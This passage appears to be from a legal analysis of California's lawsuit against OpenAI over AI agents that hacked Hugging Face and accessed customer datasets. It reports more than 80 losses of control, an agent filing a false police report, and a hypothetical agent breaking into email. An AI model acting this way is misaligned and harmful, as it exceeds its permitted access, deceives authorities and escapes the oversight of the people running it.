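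OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. These steps may help OpenAI when a judge considers which orders are still necessary. But if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

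The deception claim looks simpler. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant oversight but neglected both. Xinhua reports that the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether that gap misled anyone depends on what OpenAI had led people to expect. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

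The nuisance claim is harder to support. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI could argue that this injured one company and a few customers, not the public. California answers that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. A court would have to accept that the risk alone already interferes with the public's rights.

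The size of the penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million customers who had each read a misleading promise, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

Other plaintiffs are suing under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profits joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists incidents at several companies, including one in which an agent submitted a false report to Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property.

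California filed its suit only three weeks ago, and its claims are unproven. If its legal theory succeeds, it would also matter to anyone who runs a decoy. The bank would be in a reasonable position if Ruth broke into an email account once, with no earlier signs that it might, and a supervisor stopped it within minutes. The bank's good intentions wouldn't help much if earlier attempts were in the logs and nobody had read them.
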